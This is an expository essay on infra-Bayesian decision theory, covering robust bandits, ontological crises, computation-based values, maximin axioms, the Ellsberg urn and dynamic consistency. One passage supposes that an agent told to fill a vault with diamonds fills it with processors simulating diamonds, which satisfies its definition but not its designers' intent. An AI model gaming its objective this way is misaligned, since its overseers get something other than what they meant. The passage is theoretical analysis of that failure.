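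A regret bound does not limit the time an agent needs to calculate its next move. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives two efficient algorithms for a special case in which the arms and the outcomes each fill a ball and the rewards are linear. The first has regret of the order of T^(2/3) after T rounds, and the second improves this to √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this reduces regret from 10,000 to 1,000 after a million rounds. Kosoy and Pathak credit the improvement to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which worked from their accumulated notes.

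The proof uses the same kind of inequality as the coin example. The reward from an arm can't fall below its guaranteed value by more than a constant times the distance between the observed averages and the averages the true hypothesis allows. The agent therefore doesn't need to learn the whole hypothesis. If the adversary never uses some of its freedom, the agent can stay ignorant of that part without losing reward.

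Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. One such change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, a shape like a triangle or a pyramid. The probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes form a simplex, so the difficulty arises in a natural setting. Even an agent that knows the true hypothesis may be unable to find its best arm in a reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm is easy once the agent knows the hypothesis, but learning is still hard.

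All these bounds assume that at least one hypothesis on the agent's list is true. This assumption is much weaker than realizability, and the difference matters most when agents try to learn about each other. Suppose Alice and Bob play a repeated game, and each assumes that the other uses a strategy from some class. As Kosoy and Pathak explain, a strategy that does well against everything in the class may not itself belong to the class. If Alice's strategy is in the class, Bob's may have to be outside it, which would make Alice's assumption false. A partial description of Bob can still be true even if Alice couldn't write down his full strategy. But if every partial description on her list is false, the theorems don't apply to her.

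### Atoms in a universe of fields

So far the agent has been wrong only about probabilities. Now suppose its designers thought everything was made of atoms, but the universe is made of quantum fields, which behave like atoms only under some conditions. The effect on the agent depends on what the designers built into it about atoms.

An infra-Bayesian agent's designers might have given it the hypothesis that atoms follow certain laws and left everything else open. This hypothesis is the set of all worlds in which atoms follow those laws. If the real world is made of fields that produce such atoms, it is in the set and the agent's guarantees hold. The hypothesis needs sensible limits. For example, if it covers atoms at room temperature and leaves the interior of stars open, it can be true even if matter inside stars is nothing like ordinary atoms. If extra things never make a world worse by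 the agent's values, its choice depends only on the minimal worlds, which contain the required atoms and as little else as the hypothesis allows.

The designers might instead have given the agent the hypothesis that only atoms exist. This is false, so the real world isn't in the set. The value of the worst world in the set may still be a correct lower bound on the value of the real world. This holds if the real world contains one of the atom-only worlds unchanged, along with other things, and the agent's values satisfy the monotonicity principle. The real world is then at least as good as that atom-only world, which is at least as good as the worst one in the set.

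In the two-branch example, an agent that wrongly believes only branch A exists still chooses policy 2, like the agent that left B open. Policy 2 earns the guaranteed 6. Policy 1 would have earned 105, more than its guaranteed 5, so the error didn't make either guarantee too high. But if policy 1 yields −100 in B, its true value is −95, and the guarantee of 5 fails.

A guarantee can also fail because the extra things interfere with the atoms. Suppose the agent can store a crystal with or without a shield. In every atom-only world, storing the crystal is worth 10 without the shield and 6 with it, because using the shield subtracts 4. In the real world, radiation reduces the value of an unshielded crystal to 2. The agent leaves the crystal unshielded, because its choice depends entirely on worlds without radiation. If it had left open whether anything else could damage the crystal, it would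 have had to take that possible loss into account.

The third possibility is that the agent's values are about atoms. Its theory of fields might be perfectly accurate while its utility function still counts carbon atoms in the list of basic objects, which now contains only field values. If the utility function is undefined for such a list, the agent can't score any policy under the field hypothesis. If the function returns zero, every policy ties under that hypothesis, and the agent's choice depends on its other hypotheses.

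Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.99 to the field hypothesis, under which the universe contains nothing it values, and 0.01 to its old atomic hypothesis. Under the atomic hypothesis, one policy guarantees 10 units of diamond and another guarantees 6. The policies score 0.10 and 0.06, so the agent adopts the first and spends all its effort on a hypothesis it considers 1 per cent likely. More evidence for quantum fields would improve its predictions but wouldn't give it a new goal.

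### Carrying values from one theory to another

Researchers call this an ontological crisis. Peter de Blanc described the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) and proposed that the agent carry its utility function over from the old model to the new one. The agent looks for probabilistic maps between the states of the two models that make actions and observations in one match those in the other as closely as possible. It then values each new state by the utility of the old states it corresponds to.

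For example, suppose the old model has a lamp that is on or off, and the agent wants it on. The new model also includes whether the lamp's wire is warm or cool. If the wire's temperature doesn't affect how the lamp responds to the switch, the best map ignores it, and both new states with the lamp on get the utility that "on" had in the old model.

The structure of the models doesn't always determine which map is right. Suppose the agent values being in the left of two identical-looking rooms, and its only action is to walk to the other room. If the new model describes the same rooms in terms of particles, a map that swaps the rooms fits as well as one that doesn't. The agent needs more information to tell which room in the new model is the one it values.

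Kosoy and Appel considered another solution, in which every hypothesis comes with a translation from its physical states into a fixed set of states on which the agent's values are defined. They rejected it because the translation has the same faults as the bridge rules for sensors. Once a hypothesis includes a complicated translation from fields to paperclips, adding a simple statement about paperclips makes it only slightly more complex. The agent might then take seriously a hypothesis under which the fine-structure constant, a basic constant of physics, doubles when all paperclips are red.

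They also worried about deliberate manipulation. A powerful being in a hypothetical universe could arrange that universe's smallest components so that a very short translation made them look like the world the agent cares about. An agent that favours simple hypotheses might then conclude that its paperclips were probably in that universe, and the being could use this belief to influence the agent's actions.

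In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the agent values only computations, and all hypotheses share the same list of programs, even if the physical states are atoms in one hypothesis and fields in another. If a policy causes a valued program to run under both the atomic and the field hypothesis, it gets credit under both. The agent can therefore shift weight from one hypothesis to the other without changing its goal or translating one physical theory into the other.

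A participant in a discussion of the theory pointed out that the argument here depends mostly on the idea that value belongs to computations. Infra-Bayesianism's role is to establish which programs are running.

### From gliders to diamonds

Few people would describe what they want as a list of programs, so the theory needs a way to express ordinary goals in those terms. Kosoy and Appel show how to do this for an agent that wants gliders in the Game of Life. The Game of Life takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. In each generation, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four generations.

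The construction assigns a utility to each set α, the set of computational universes that physics can't tell apart:

1. For every number of generations t, take the program that calculates a cell's state from the cells that could have influenced it t generations earlier. In the Game of Life, those cells form a square with 2t + 1 cells on each side.
2. Consider every finite patch of history, which specifies the states of some cells in some generations. A patch that includes a cell must also include all the earlier cells that could have influenced it.
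3. Count a patch as real if, in every member of α, the programs output exactly the states that the patch specifies.
4. For each real patch, fill in the rest of the grid's history in the worst possible way and calculate the utility of the result.
5. Take the highest of these utilities.

Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if a certain 5-by-5 square of cells contains a glider in generation 4, and 0 otherwise. Those 25 cells depend on 49 cells in generation 3, 81 in generation 2, 121 in generation 1 and 169 at the start, so the patch has 445 entries. A computer can make it real by running the Game of Life for four generations from a suitable pattern on a 13-by-13 board. This assumes the agent knows that four single steps give the same result as a program that jumps four generations ahead.

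If the computer stops after three generations, no real patch includes the glider in generation 4. The worst way to fill in the rest leaves the square empty, since it doesn't have to follow the rules of the game, so the utility is 0. An agent that could run the fourth generation with a penalty of 0.1 would score 0.9 for running it and 0 for stopping, provided the hypothesis doesn't guarantee that the calculation happens elsewhere. These scores are the same whether the agent's theory describes the computer as atoms or fields.

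This construction automatically satisfies the monotonicity principle. When physics fixes more outputs, α gets smaller and more patches may count as real, so the highest utility can't fall. Oddly, the definition also counts every starting pattern as real, because no computation is needed to produce it. An agent that wanted a glider in generation 0 would therefore have full utility in every universe, even one that ran no programs.

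To apply the method to diamonds, the designer replaces the rules of the game with a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a definition. Kosoy and Appel suggest classical physics, with diamonds defined by their physical or chemical properties, or a simple form of quantum mechanics, with diamonds defined by their molecular structure. The two definitions might include the same stones in our universe but different ones elsewhere, and Kosoy and Appel don't think either is the one right choice. Knightian uncertainty can represent what the theory leaves unspecified, but they left open how to handle a theory in which events happen by chance.

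The agent can now believe in quantum fields and still want diamonds, even if its hypothesis about the fields doesn't mention carbon. Where the fields form a diamond, their state carries information about the outputs of the carbon program. How fully the diamond realises that program depends on how reliable this information is, as with the lamp that imperfectly recorded a primality test.

A computer that runs the carbon program also realises it, so by this definition a sufficiently detailed simulation of a diamond is as good as a diamond. It could be better, since the computer follows the textbook theory exactly and real carbon may follow it only approximately. An agent built to fill a vault with diamonds might therefore fill it with processors instead, which would satisfy the definition but probably not what its designers intended.

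Kosoy and Appel think human preferences may not be very different from the desire for diamonds. Most of what people value involves other people and their relationships, so a "theory of people" implicit in our brains could take the place of the carbon program, though nobody has written such a theory down.

### Whether computations are a safer foundation

An agent that takes computations as basic, rather than atoms, could still be wrong about what is basic. When a reader asked how adding a set of physical states was supposed to solve the problem of identifying the right ontology, Kosoy answered that it wasn't supposed to. The theory is built on the assertion that computational facts are the correct ontology, and it includes ways to translate other ontologies into that one.

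The agent's utility function is defined over computations rather than atoms, so it has a value under every physical hypothesis. Physicists could discover that there are no atoms, but that wouldn't change the output of a program that tests whether a number is prime. The function may still fail to capture what the designer wanted. If the designer picked a theory of carbon that nothing in the universe resembles, even a hard, shiny stone would not realise the program. In the 2021 version, the agent can't conclude that the designer meant a different program, because its utility function is fixed. Kosoy and Appel listed uncertainty about that function as a topic for later work.

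The deeper risk is that some things people value aren't computations. Suppose pain is bad because of something about living tissue, and a program with the same inputs and outputs has no experience. A physicalist agent would care about the program anyway. No observation could correct this mistake, because the agent's predictions would all be right.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the theory a plausible guess but doubted that it had resolved such questions. He granted that it gives consistent answers, but said that many mistaken theories do too. He wanted an account that would start from his own confusions and clear them up. These included whether logic or physics comes first, and whether a person starts running a different algorithm after a few drinks. As he understood the theory, taking it seriously would mean believing that the universe contains an assignment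 of outputs to programs in addition to its physical state.

Kosoy replied that explaining people's intuitions is useful but unreliable evidence, because human psychology is messy. She prefers to ask whether a claim leads to an elegant mathematical theory, whether that theory meets reasonable requirements and fits with other well-supported theories, and whether someone can prove that any requirement it fails is impossible to meet. She had rejected objective morality this way, because a coherent theory of agents allows them to have any utility function.

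Part of Soares's worry can be answered without treating the list of possible program outputs as part of the universe. An agent that hasn't worked out whether a number is prime needs some way to represent both possibilities, and the list can do this. The set α is harder to explain this way, because it is supposed to describe what physics itself determines about those outputs. By Kosoy's own tests, the theory is unfinished, since it lacks a learning theory and nobody has proved that one is impossible.

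Abram Demski, who also researches the foundations of agency, had raised a different difficulty in an exchange about an earlier version of Kosoy's approach. He asked what would happen if people valued beautiful things whether or not anyone observed them. It is unclear which objects such a value applies to. Kosoy found the example too vague to assess because it didn't specify what a "thing" was or what it meant for one to exist. She could make sense of valuing wild nature, if wild nature was one of the agent's original concepts, or of wanting certain computations to produce outputs with some mathematical property called beauty.

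Demski also asked how an agent should combine values from two ontologies that hardly overlap. One example is a caricature of classical economics, in which only individuals have utility and the market sets the exchange rate between one person's utility and another's. The other is a hippie ontology, in which people and places have good or bad energy and friends can be on the same wavelength. Taking a weighted average of the two views wouldn't reconcile them. Keeping only the worlds that fit both descriptions wouldn't either, because the two mostly describe different things. Demski thought reconciling them takes philosophical work, which might go on forever without producing a final utility function over complete descriptions of the world.

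Kosoy answered that he was mixing up two questions. Her theory is about the preferences an ideal agent can have, and human preferences are only partly coherent. She saw no reason why a natural piece of mathematics should determine how people should reconcile economics with good vibrations. She suggested modeling people as having preferences that change over time, and letting an AI learn how those preferences change.

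This protects the theory from Demski's example but leaves a practical problem. People change their values through argument and reflection, but also through exhaustion, advertising and fear. An AI could learn to predict all of these changes and still need to be told which ones to respect.

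## Testing whether such an agent is coherent

Kosoy's theory is about ideal agents, which people usually expect to be coherent. Coherence includes several separate requirements. The agent's preferences at any one time should obey reasonable axioms. It should still follow its plans after seeing evidence that it knew might come. Nobody should be able to drain its money with a series of bets. A physicalist agent's beliefs about physics should also fit its beliefs about what programs output.

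### The axioms behind the maximin rule

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball at random, and a winning bet pays $100, which counts here as a utility of 1.

| Bet | Possible chances of winning | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
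| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people, and any agent that follows the maximin rule, prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". A Bayesian can't have both preferences. The first requires red to be more probable than black, while the second requires black to be more probable than red, because yellow wins in both of its bets.

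Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, worked out exactly which preferences the maximin rule produces. An agent in their model can mix two bets by letting a device with known odds, such as a coin, decide which bet applies. The version that Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989 has the same six axioms:

1. Weak order: the agent can compare any two bets, and its preferences never run in a circle.
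2. Certainty-independence: if the agent mixes two bets with the same sure payoff in the same proportions, their ranking stays the same.
3. Continuity: if the agent prefers f to g and g to h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture is worse.
4. Monotonicity: if f pays at least as well as g whatever happens, the agent likes f at least as much as g.
5. Uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between two bets, it likes any mixture of them at least as much as either one.
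6. Non-degeneracy: the agent isn't indifferent between all bets.

An agent satisfies the first five axioms if and only if it ranks bets by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of probability distributions. If it also satisfies the sixth, its preferences determine the set uniquely.

The proof begins with sure payoffs and ordinary lotteries, where certainty-independence gives the agent an ordinary utility function. Continuity implies that every other bet is worth as much as one of these, which determines its value. Uncertainty aversion implies that the value of a mixture is never below the average of the separate values. A function with this property is the minimum of a family of linear functions. Each of these is expected utility under some probability distribution, and those distributions make up the set.

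Expected utility theory needs the full independence axiom, under which mixing two bets with any third bet, not just a sure payoff, does not change their ranking. The maximin rule violates this axiom in Ellsberg's urn. The agent prefers a bet on red, which guarantees 1/3, to a bet on black, which guarantees 0. This preference reverses if a fair coin decides whether each bet is kept or replaced by a bet on yellow. The mixture of red and yellow guarantees only 1/6, because there may be no yellow balls, while the mixture of black and yellow guarantees 1/3, because black and yellow balls together always make up 2/3 of the urn.

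Gilboa and Schmeidler see this as a reason to weaken the independence axiom, which ignores hedging. A bet on yellow hedges a bet on black but not a bet on red. A sure payoff can't hedge anything, so they keep independence for mixtures with sure payoffs, a condition called certainty-independence.

An infra-Bayesian agent that has seen no evidence satisfies all six axioms, provided that its hypotheses are sets of probability distributions and that it isn't indifferent to everything. This holds for any prior over hypotheses, because the whole prior is equivalent to one large set. But the theorem doesn't determine which set the agent should have. Someone who was certain, for no reason, that all 60 balls were black could also satisfy the axioms.

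### Why updating each distribution separately fails

Suppose the agent has bet on "black or yellow", which guarantees it 2/3. Someone then looks at the ball, announces that it isn't yellow, and lets the agent change the black part of its bet to red.

An obvious way to update is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set. If black had probability p before the announcement, red now has probability (1/3)/(1/3 + p). This is 1 if the urn has no black balls and 1/3 if it has 60. Betting on red therefore guarantees 1/3 and betting on black guarantees 0, so the agent switches to red.

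If the agent always does this, it wins on red or yellow instead of on black or yellow. That halves its original guarantee, even though it knew from the start that it might hear this announcement.

A bookmaker could make money from the switch. Suppose the agent holds a ticket on "red or yellow", and the bookmaker offers to exchange it for "black or yellow" for $10. The agent accepts, because its guarantee rises from about $33 to $57. If the ball isn't yellow, the bookmaker announces this and offers to change black to red for another $10. The agent accepts again and is back to its original ticket, having paid $20. If the ball is yellow, the agent wins the $100 it would have won without switching, but has paid $10.

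An agent that foresaw its own switch would refuse the first exchange. But if it already held "black or yellow", it would pay up to $33 to avoid hearing whether the ball was yellow, even though the information is free and true.

Kosoy explained on AXRP that the best maximin policy often hedges between possible events. Once one of them has happened, an agent that updates each distribution separately stops considering the others, so it has no reason to keep following that policy.

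### Keeping the payoff on the excluded colour

The infra-Bayesian update includes what the agent would have received if the evidence had been different. Let g be its utility on the excluded outcomes, here yellow, and let f be its utility on the outcomes that remain possible. Write E(f, g) for the lowest expected utility of the whole arrangement over the original set. After the evidence, the value of f is

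[E(f, g) − E(0, g)] / [E(1, g) − E(0, g)].

For each pair (m, b), Kosoy and Appel's rule first moves the value of the excluded outcomes into b, as in the earlier coin example. It then subtracts the same amount from every b and rescales, so that the worst possible arrangement is worth 0 and the best is worth 1.

The agent doesn't switch because, once g is fixed, the formula subtracts the same number from every option's value and divides by the same positive number. This keeps the options in the same order, so the best option after the evidence is the one that was best in the original plan. If the denominator is zero, nothing the agent does on the remaining outcomes can improve its worst case, and the update is undefined.

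For the urn, the results depend on what a yellow ball would have paid.

| Payoff on yellow | Value of red | Value of black | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1 | 0 | Red |
| $50 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Either |
| $100 | 1/3 | 2/3 | Black |

The last row applies to the agent with "black or yellow", so that agent keeps black. An agent that updated each distribution separately would value red at 1/3 and black at 0 in every row.

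The same method protects the agent from an objection based on dilation, which happens when evidence makes a precise probability imprecise. The philosopher Seamus Bradley defends sets of probabilities against this objection in his doctoral thesis on decisions under scientific uncertainty. Suppose the agent has a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin landed heads. An expert will say whether the coin "matches" an unrelated claim the agent knows nothing about. It matches if the coin landed heads and the claim is true, or if it landed tails and the claim is false. If the expert reports a match, heads is as probable as the claim, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If the expert reports a mismatch, the probability of heads could also be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that updated each distribution separately would therefore sell the ticket for $1 whatever the expert said, even though it was worth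 $50 before the report.

The infra-Bayesian agent compares whole plans. Keeping the ticket after either report is worth $50. Selling it for $1 after a match and keeping it after a mismatch guarantees only 50 cents, because the coin might land heads only when the claim is true. So the agent keeps the ticket.

### What consistency over time costs

Infra-Bayesian agents violate what economists call "consequentialism", the requirement that choices after some evidence shouldn't depend on outcomes the evidence has excluded. Two such agents can have the same beliefs about the urn, hear that the ball isn't yellow, and face the same choice between red and black, yet choose differently because yellow would have paid one of them $100 and the other nothing.

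Anyone with Ellsberg's preferences has to give up either consequentialism or consistency over time. Once the agent hears that the ball isn't yellow, consistency requires it to choose red if yellow pays nothing and black if yellow pays $100, because it preferred those bets beforehand. Consequentialism requires the same choice in both cases.

The economist Peter Hammond used consistency over time to argue that everyone should maximise expected utility. In response, *Beliefs and Dynamic Consistency* proposes a weaker kind of consistency, which models with sets of priors can satisfy. It doesn't imply Savage's full sure-thing principle, the rule that a payoff two bets share shouldn't affect the choice between them. Kosoy and Appel keep consistency and drop consequentialism. Their agent couldn't otherwise pay in counterfactual mugging, where the only reason to pay is in a branch that didn't happen.

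So the agent may, without contradiction, ignore a branch that might exist while counting one that it knows it isn't in. It ignores an optional branch because leaving it out doesn't change any policy's guarantee, and it counts the branch with the excluded colour because the payoff there affects which world is worst.

The agent's preferences after evidence may also violate certainty-independence. Suppose yellow would have paid $50, so red and black tie. Now suppose a coin flip determines whether the agent's bet applies or pays nothing. The value of red falls from 1/2 to 1/4 while black stays at 1/2, so the agent now prefers black. Mixing both bets with the same sure payoff has changed their ranking, which certainty-independence rules out. If the coin flip had also halved the payoff on yellow, the tie would have remained. The axioms still hold for complete plans, but not for the part of a plan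 that remains after some payoffs are fixed.

The evidence also changes the weights of the agent's hypotheses. A Bayesian multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel prove a similar rule in which the multiplier is E(1, g) − E(0, g), the denominator of the update formula. This difference measures how much the agent still has at stake under that hypothesis.

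Suppose the agent gives equal weight to Ellsberg's urn and to an urn known to hold 30 red, 10 black and 50 yellow balls. When it learns that the ball isn't yellow, it multiplies the second urn's weight by 4/9, whatever yellow would have paid. It multiplies the weight of Ellsberg's urn by 1/3 if yellow would have paid nothing, and by 1 if yellow would have paid $100. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the weight of Ellsberg's urn falls to 0.43 in the first case and rises to 0.69 in the second. These weights are hard to interpret as degrees of belief, because the payoff on yellow has no bearing on which urn the ball came from.

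In the urn examples, the chance of each observation doesn't depend on the agent's policy. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* covers cases where it does, by assigning each policy its own set of pairs. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a standard example, a traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver who is good at predicting people will probably rescue him only if he would pay $100 on reaching town. Suppose he has a 99 per cent chance of rescue if his policy is to pay and a 1 per cent chance if it is to refuse. His utility is 0 for death, 0.4 for rescue with payment and 0.5 for rescue without payment.

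Once he is in town, paying is worth 0.4 and refusing 0.5, so he refuses if he updates in the ordinary way. The infra-Bayesian update keeps the different chances of getting there, which makes paying worth 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 and refusing 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so he pays. The values are much closer if he has to treat the driver's prediction as unknown and use the Nirvana trick. With Nirvana worth 1, paying is worth only 0.01, because the driver may wrongly expect him to refuse and leave him to die 99 times in 100. Paying is still better than refusing, which is worth 0.005, but small changes to the problem can lead to the wrong choice, as with the transparent boxes.

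### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that no decision rule for imprecise probabilities is satisfactory. Suppose an agent thinks an event's probability lies between 0.1 and 0.8, and someone offers it two bets, one right after the other.

| Choice | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A only | −$10 | $15 | −$5 |
| Bet B only | $15 | −$10 | −$7.50 |
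| Both | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Elga assumes that an agent who knows both offers are coming, and cares only about money, shouldn't turn down both, because accepting both earns $5 for certain. A Bayesian never turns down both, because it refuses A only if it assigns the event a probability above 0.6, and B only if that probability is below 0.4. An imprecise agent that considers each bet on its own refuses A because the probability might be 0.8, then refuses B because it might be 0.1.

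The agent could avoid this by picking one number from its range and sticking to it, but then it would choose exactly like a Bayesian. Another fix would require it to accept B if it had refused A. Elga objected that B's payoffs are the same whether or not somebody offered A earlier, so the earlier offer shouldn't require the agent to accept B.

An infra-Bayesian agent that knows about both offers avoids the problem because it scores whole policies. Accepting both has the highest guarantee, so it accepts A. When B is offered, the agent already has A, and adding B raises its guarantee from −$5 to $5. Elga's objection about a past offer doesn't apply, because the agent has an ordinary reason to accept B as a hedge for a bet it holds.

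The agent can still miss the $5 if the second offer is a surprise. It refuses A, and when B arrives it can no longer use A as a hedge, so it refuses B too. If it gives the second offer probability q, accepting A is worth 5q − 5(1 − q), so it accepts when q is above one half. If it has complete Knightian uncertainty about whether the second offer will come, it refuses A. A Bayesian would never end up with neither bet, even when surprised, so Elga has identified a real difference. How much this counts against the agent depends on whether a rational agent should take every sure gain that turns out to have been available, or only those it could have known about.

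Missing a gain is also less serious than accepting a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. The infra-Bayesian agent never accepts one, because it takes a bet only if the bet doesn't lower the guarantee on everything it already has. If it starts with nothing, its guarantee starts at zero and can't go below that, whereas a certain loss would make the guarantee negative. Learning new evidence doesn't make the agent vulnerable to a Dutch book either, because the update preserves the ranking of whole plans.

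Traditional Dutch book arguments for precise probabilities assume that an agent has one price at which it will take either side of a bet. An agent whose probability for an event ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 will pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the event happens, and won't sell that bet for less than 80 cents. It won't trade between those prices, so a bookmaker can't exploit it there. Bradley criticises these arguments and others meant to show that precise probability is the only adequate model of uncertainty.

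### Policies that tie

Ignoring optional branches causes a different problem, which arises even without a bookmaker. Suppose policies X and Y both yield 5 in branch A of the two-branch universe, but in branch B, if it exists, X yields 0 and Y yields 100. If the agent's only hypothesis leaves open whether B exists, both policies score 5, so the agent is indifferent between them.

Y is never worse than X and may be much better. The monotonicity axiom allows the tie, because it requires only that the agent like Y at least as much as X. A stricter axiom, under which any possible advantage counts, would rule out the plain maximin rule. Such ties are common for this kind of agent, because they arise whenever an action affects only optional branches. If the agent could warn the people in B of a disaster without making A worse off, it would have no reason to do so.

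In the two-branch example, the agent had a tie of this kind between ignoring the signal from B and switching to policy 1 when it arrives. The infra-Bayesian update preserves the original ranking, including the tie, so the agent is still indifferent between 6 and 105 after the signal. An agent that updated each world separately would drop the world without B and switch.

One remedy is to discard dominated policies before choosing. A policy is dominated if another does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. This eliminates both X and the plan that ignores the signal. But it only works when the better policy does no worse in any world. If Y yielded 4.999 in A, it would no longer dominate X, and the agent would choose X to gain 0.001 in A.

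Another rule compares the second-worst worlds whenever the worst ones tie. Its result can depend on how we count the worlds. Suppose policy A yields 5 in the first world and 8 in the second, while policy B yields 9 and 5. Their second-worst values are 8 and 9, so B wins. If we describe the second world as two worlds that differ in some irrelevant detail, A yields 5, 8 and 8, while B yields 9, 5 and 5. The second-worst values are then 8 and 5, so A wins.

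The agent can also give a small weight δ to a hypothesis that guarantees B. Y then scores 5 + 100δ and X scores 5, so the agent prefers Y even if Y has a small disadvantage. But any δ above 0.01 also reverses the choice between policies 1 and 2, so the weight does more than break ties. The designer has to decide how much B should count, which is the judgement that Knightian uncertainty was meant to avoid.

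A more drastic change is to replace the maximin rule. Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule measures how far each policy falls short of the best policy for each world, then chooses the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. It picks Y over X. It also picks policy 1 over policy 2, because policy 1 falls short by at most 1 and policy 2 by as much as 99. Leonid Hurwicz's rule, which averages each policy's worst and best cases, can also break the tie. The axioms don't support either replacement. Gilboa and Schmeidler note that their result supports minimising the largest loss, not the largest regret.

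X and Y differ only in B, so any rule that distinguishes them must depend on B. If the agent discards dominated policies, it needs the larger worlds only to compare policies that would otherwise tie. Under minimax regret or Hurwicz's rule, it needs them for every choice, so minimal worlds are no longer enough.

### Fitting beliefs about programs to beliefs about physics

A physicalist agent can rank its policies consistently and still have beliefs that don't make sense together. Suppose it believes that the universe runs a primality test exactly when the test's output is 1. If the output is 0, the test isn't running, so nothing physical should depend on the output. Changing the output to 1 should therefore leave the universe as it was, with the test still not running, which contradicts the agent's belief that the test runs when its output is 1.

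Kosoy gives conditions that rule out such combinations in her notes on how a physicalist agent could learn mathematics. She divides a hypothesis into two parts. One is a set M of measures over computational universes, which represents the agent's beliefs about what programs output. The other is a rule ξ, which gives, for each computational universe y, a set of measures over the possible sets α of computational universes that physics can't tell apart. The conditions are:

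1. Every α that ξ(y) allows contains y.
2. Take any measure in ξ(y) and delete the weight on every α that doesn't contain some other universe y′. The result must be in ξ(y′).
3. Take any measure in M and use ξ to choose an α for each y. Replace each y with s(y), for any function s, and delete the weight wherever s(y) isn't in α. The resulting measure over computational universes must be in M.

The agent's mistaken belief about the primality test violates the second condition. The agent starts with α = {0, 1} when the output is 0 and α = {1} when the output is 1. Since {0, 1} contains 1, the condition requires {0, 1} to be possible when the output is 1 as well. The corrected belief allows any probability that the test is running when the output is 1.

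The third condition concerns what the agent can know about outputs that nothing computes. Because s can move all the probability to either output, the condition rules out a Bayesian who thinks the test isn't running and gives each output a probability of one half. M must therefore contain certainty in each output and every mixture of the two, which is complete Knightian uncertainty. The agent can keep its original probabilities only if it changes its beliefs about physics to include the test running.

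Kosoy states that each part has a unique smallest repair. Any ξ that meets the first condition has one smallest extension that also meets the second. Given that extended rule, any M has one smallest extension that meets the third. The smallest repair is the one that adds the fewest possibilities, regardless of how much a universe contains.

The repair is unique because the second and third conditions both have the form "if this is allowed, that must be allowed too". If two sets of beliefs obey such conditions, so does the set of possibilities they share. The possibilities shared by all acceptable extensions therefore form the smallest acceptable extension.

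A designer can therefore write an incomplete description of physics and derive the rest without choosing between competing repairs. But the repair never removes a possibility, so it can only lower the agent's guarantees or leave them unchanged. It may make a careless starting belief coherent by adding so many possibilities that the belief rules out almost nothing, as happened with the Bayesian's fifty-fifty belief. Kosoy also leaves open whether every good hypothesis must divide into separate parts about mathematics and physics.

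Kosoy's learning agent also gives up some consistency over time when the evidence is mathematical. In one version of counterfactual mugging, the predictor uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin. It asks for $100 if the digit is even and offers a prize if it is odd. An agent that settled its whole policy before calculating anything might agree to pay. Kosoy's agent learns the digit by calculation, so it eventually stops paying if the predictor keeps using the same digit, but it pays if the predictor uses a new one each time. Kosoy defends this as a reasonable compromise between learning and keeping to earlier plans, but she has not yet worked out exactly when a digit counts as new.
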